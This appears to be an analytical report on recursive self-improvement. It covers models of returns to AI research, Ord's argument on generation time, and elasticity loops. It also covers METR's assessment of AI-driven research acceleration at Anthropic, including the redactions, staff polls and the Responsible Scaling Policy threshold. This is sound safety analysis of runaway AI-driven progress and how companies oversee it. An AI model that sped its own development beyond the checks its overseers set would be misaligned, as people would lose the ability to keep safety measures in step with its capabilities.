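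One problem with these estimates of r is that they measure research effort by counting the people who have published in a subfield. Suppose efficiency doubles 14 times while the number of authors doubles ten times, which gives an r of 1.4. If useful ideas also came from a neighbouring field that grew faster, so that the true effort doubled 15 times, r would be 0.93. If the neighbouring field grew more slowly, r would be above 1.4.

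Growth in computing power is a more serious problem, because past gains that depended on larger training runs probably bias the estimates upwards. If 30 percent of the measured doublings would not have happened with a fixed supply of chips, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.98. Thirty percent isn't an extreme assumption, given how much past progress Gundlach and colleagues traced to the Transformer.

The parameters behind the estimates also look odd. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three subfields. But λ is supposed to represent duplicated work, so it should be 1 or below. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimate of λ may be this high because it includes gains that came from the chips researchers were given over the same period.

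### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these averages to project what would happen after full automation. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current rate, nine doublings take

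4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By the end of those 17 months, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The projection holds only if r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

It also leaves out the initial jump, since the first doubling takes as long as it does now with human researchers. If millions of automated researchers first cut the doubling time to one month, the same nine doublings would take less than four months. But the result depends on λ and β separately, not only on r. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72, the difference between λ and β would shrink to 0.28, and the tenfold increase would take about 23 months instead of 17.

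Eth and Davidson's report, published by Forethought, does include a jump. They suggest that automation might shorten the doubling time for efficiency from about six months to one or two, and use one month for illustration. If r is then 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. They compare that, very loosely, with the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined.

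A fading process can also start very fast. With a first doubling of three days and an r of 0.9, the first year brings about 30 doublings, or five years' worth of progress at today's rate. The second year brings only about 1.5 years' worth and the third about one. During the first year, people would have difficulty telling this process from the start of an explosion.

Davidson's estimate of a 10 to 40 percent chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year looks cautious compared with this model. If the doubling time starts at one month, an r of about 1.07 is enough to produce that gain. He presumably allows heavily for limits that the equation leaves out, such as scarce experiment compute, which may cap progress.

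Those limits have to matter eventually. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software can improve by about 13 orders of magnitude in total, or 43 doublings. If Chan and colleagues' series continued that far, then after the first nine doublings, the other 34 would all happen within seven weeks, and the last would take about two minutes. Chan and colleagues don't claim this would happen. They note that economists have validated such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations break down when taken to the limit.

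### Generation time

According to Ord's paper, the two-minute doubling arises because the equation is continuous, meaning that every small gain immediately helps to produce the next one. In reality, a laboratory has to find an improvement, build it into an AI system and put that system to work. The time taken to go around this feedback loop once is the generation time.

He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A continuous equation describes steps this short well enough, but in AI research each step may last months or years.

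In the first example, every generation takes one year, but the gains grow. The first generation doubles software quality, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. In the second example, every generation doubles quality, but the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ord takes this second example from Ray Solomonoff, who used it in 1985 for AI that speeds up computer chips. The last column repeats the second example with a minimum of three months per generation.

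| Years elapsed | Fixed generations, growing gains | Shrinking generations, steady gains | Shrinking generations with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,024 | No limit | 32 |
| 5 | 32,768 | No limit | 512 |

With generations of fixed length, quality grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. If the generations keep shrinking, quality reaches a vertical asymptote after four years, even though each generation only doubles it, because infinitely many generations fit into that time. If they can't shrink below a minimum length, growth eventually becomes an ordinary exponential, with quality multiplying by 16 each year.

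Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite total. If the generations took one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 of them would fit into the first ten years and the last of those would take under an hour, but the total time would still grow without limit. No gain per generation, however large, could then produce an asymptote.

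In a continuous model, growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If researchers learn from each other, so that each becomes slightly more productive as the workforce grows, dA/dt might be proportional to A × log A. Quality (A) then rises from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million at equal intervals. Ord thinks such growth is possible only in a narrow range of continuous models, but is the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth in models where each generation takes time.

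He considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains should soon run out. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. He finds it plausible that growth would first accelerate as machines replaced people in the research process, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off as software approached some limit.

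Nobody expects progress to become infinite, so the argument matters more for projections over a year or two. The ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' series takes about two weeks, while the largest training runs can take three months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, the pace would level off at 1.5 times today's, and nine doublings would take 29 months. The series' schedule is possible only if one generation of models can bring several doublings, or if most gains come from improvements that don't need a new model.

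Ord writes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without compounding, would bring many of the same dangers as compounding growth would, because a decade of progress would happen each year.

### Is the loop strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists and AI researchers, measures the strength of the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The paper multiplies the elasticities along each loop from AI capability through research and back to capability.

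Applied to Jones's equation, the loop has two links. Let e be the elasticity of research labour with respect to software quality, so that labour is proportional to A^e instead of A. The growth rate then rises only if λ × e is greater than β, or

e × r > 1

After full automation, e is 1, so each gain speeds up the next if r is greater than 1. While people still do part of the work, e is smaller, because better software doesn't increase the number of people. With an r of 1.4, e has to exceed 0.71 for progress to accelerate.

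*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds, by a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, claims that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. If he means the product e × r, his claim implies that it is now between 0.1 and 0.2. With an r of 1.4, doubling the quality of AI software would then add only 5 to 10 percent to research labour.

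These calculations are compatible with the tenfold projection because they describe research that still depends on people, while the projection starts once research no longer does. Chan and colleagues also accept that the gains from automation are still below the threshold. AI systems could close a gap of the size Naam describes by taking over the remaining work, without any change in r, but the gap could last a long time if a few important tasks proved hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of software and hardware research produces an explosion despite such tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks would be hard to automate.

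Two of the researchers who made this calculation describe the choice of numbers in METR's note as "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure of the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The disagreement is mainly about how completely AI can replace researchers and how much r would fall if the number of chips stopped growing. A forecaster who expects full automation soon and accepts an r of 1.4 should expect acceleration, while one who thinks 30 percent of past gains came from scale should expect a jump followed by a gradual slowdown.

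It is also unclear which capabilities the loop would improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An agent can quickly test whether a change makes a model train faster, so AI research may supply its own training data. In other fields, such as biology, feedback can be slower, noisier and more expensive. The loop could therefore improve AI's ability to do AI research long before it had a comparable effect elsewhere.

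Ord shows that even measuring the loop's returns over a limited period can't establish whether growth will explode, because the returns may rise or fall later. Near the threshold, a small measurement error also reverses the forecast. He would still count an elasticity above 1 as some evidence, along with how it has changed and how far generation times can fall. He suggests governments might require leading companies to report generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

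## The speed-up measured inside AI companies

Only the companies hold the data that would show how fast their research is speeding up. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to an unusually large amount of this data, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report is the best evidence so far on how much progress has sped up inside a leading AI company. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025.

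### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with records of training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The team did not try the unreleased models or ask to, and Anthropic turned down a few of its requests for data.

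Anthropic also had the right to remove anything non-public before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasons for thinking AI caused the acceleration. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they rested on something it couldn't publish. It concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR would like.

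Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason for the redactions, but because of them outsiders can check little beyond the benchmark scores.

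### The slope of one index

The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines each model's results on many tests into one score, like the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the two years before. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment thread on LessWrong, gives the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend would have been about 15.

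On a scale like the one Ho and colleagues used, equal steps in the score correspond to equal multiples of training compute, so doubling the slope squares the multiple that a year's progress is worth. If a year's progress used to be worth ten times as much compute, a year at twice the pace is worth a hundred times as much.

Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The extra data points also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

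The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the error in each model's score. The slope also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions gave values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

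METR's overall estimate is therefore less precise than the benchmark result: it puts the acceleration at a factor of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate also draws on the redacted evidence, and the team was not unanimous. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so doubling its pace would require a remarkable increase in other inputs. Most of the team were persuaded anyway, which suggests that the redacted evidence supported the same conclusion as the index, though outsiders cannot tell how strongly.

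### How much of it AI caused

Anthropic's training compute has kept growing, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez relays METR's view that none of these explains why it lasted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on an explanation, though one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

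The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have made its progress about 1.7 times as fast. Replacing the doubling with METR's figures of 1.3 and 3, and keeping the 80 percent, gives factors of about 1.2 and 2.1.

AI mostly assisted people. One researcher told METR that staff now test many more ideas with AI than before, when they skipped some experiments because each one took a day or two to code. This closely resembles Krueger's complaint about people entering experiments by hand, except that the slow part was writing the code rather than typing in a setting. People still chose the ideas and interpreted the results. Employees described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. According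 to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### Twelve times as productive, twice the pace

Anthropic's employees report a much larger gain than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much AI helped them. In October they estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

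The two figures could both be right. Suppose a researcher needs twelve hours to code an experiment and digest its result, and the run takes six. If AI makes her part 12 times as fast, it takes one hour and the loop drops from eighteen hours to seven, a loop speed-up of 2.6. Her progress speed-up is smaller if she learns less from the extra experiments than from the old ones, or if some of the company's progress came from bigger training runs that her work doesn't affect.

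In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra runs the calculation in the other direction and asks how much faster researchers must have become for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Her first step is that capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference:

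required speed-up in algorithms = 2 + (compute growth ÷ algorithm growth)

where both growth rates are the old ones, on a logarithmic scale. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

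Cotra then gives labour and experiment compute equal weights and sets the substitution parameter ρ to 0, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, researchers need to be about ten times as fast. Each then does ten days of work in a day, including the reading and thinking, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff.

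Ten is close to the 12 in the polls, but almost any answer from the staff between three and twenty would have matched some reasonable version of the calculation. With equal weights, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes about 12 times the labour if ρ is −0.2 and about 22 times if ρ is −0.4. If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.3, algorithms that used to contribute half of all progress need to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 times the labour at a ρ of 0.

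METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. It had made similar complaints in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk (METR, 2026). It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

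An earlier self-report of a fourfold productivity gain had also met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the figure were right, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much. Someone voting on Slack is probably thinking of a task that went well rather than the whole working week.

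Code counts do not rely on anyone's impression. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. All the standard economic models he tried gave that result. But he assumes that each line of the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and language models can produce long code as easily as short code. He says colleagues at METR disagree with him.

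### Did Anthropic only catch up?

When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and account for part of the apparent doubling. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies a poor comparison and give no reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic.

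*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, proposes a different cause for the acceleration. On the public Epoch index, the best score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Scores for Anthropic's models did not accelerate in this way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

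So OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about the same factor, and the industry's frontier did not speed up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to cause it. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost a year later, from large-scale reinforcement learning that trains models to reason.

The published evidence does not rule this out. OpenAI's slope stayed high after its break, so Anthropic's sustained acceleration is only weak evidence that AI assistance is responsible. METR lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration. It also grants that other causes mattered in late 2025, but it does not disclose most of its reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause.

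Some evidence also counts against nostalgebraist's explanation. If Anthropic had merely made the same one-time switch as OpenAI, its pace should now hold steady, but METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently. Similar accelerations at two companies can also have different causes.

Model size might explain another part of the rise. Anthropic's largest models used to be in its Opus family and are now in Mythos. A commenter, dprkay, redrew METR's chart in several ways and suggests that the scores jumped when Mythos arrived and then climbed at 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but they fit a jump followed by a smaller acceleration quite well. This informal fit is based on a small number of models, and METR's own estimate is based on not many more.

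### Tasks with clear answers

AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR limits its conclusion to such tasks. This matters for research because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run experiments for days but failed on open questions that had no score. Anthropic's models might be improving twice as fast at gradable work while their judgement about what to try next improves more slowly.

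The index could also understate progress. METR notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. The team may also be underestimating the acceleration if AI is speeding up research further as it takes over more tasks.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. The doubling is weak evidence of how much chips will eventually limit the gain from more research labour. Even a ceiling of about 6, the value for a ρ of −0.4 with equal weights, would still allow algorithms to improve three times as fast.

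### Anthropic's own threshold

A doubled pace has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company's safety measures will keep up with its models. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, caused the change. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold, and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development by then, according to Rodriguez.

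Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

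That indicator would have reached two if it had been just 1.5 percent higher, while METR's highest estimate is more than twice its lowest. A safety commitment that depends on whether the true value is above or below two will be hard to apply to data like these. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

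Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market launch filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's findings and the policy's wording, she thinks it already has. She may be right if the acceleration is close to two, but 1.4 would not be enough. The baseline also matters, because METR compared the past year with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

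### Counting the work that AI leads

Another measure of automation is how much of the research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

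The growth is very fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data. Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection extends a few months of data over more than a year.

If the 26 percent is a share of working time, Amdahl's law implies that even doing that part instantly, with the rest unchanged, would make research only 1.35 times as fast. For an acceleration as large as METR's, most of the gain would have to come from help with work that people still lead, which is how the staff described it in the interviews.

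In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

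OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents can finish does not measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.
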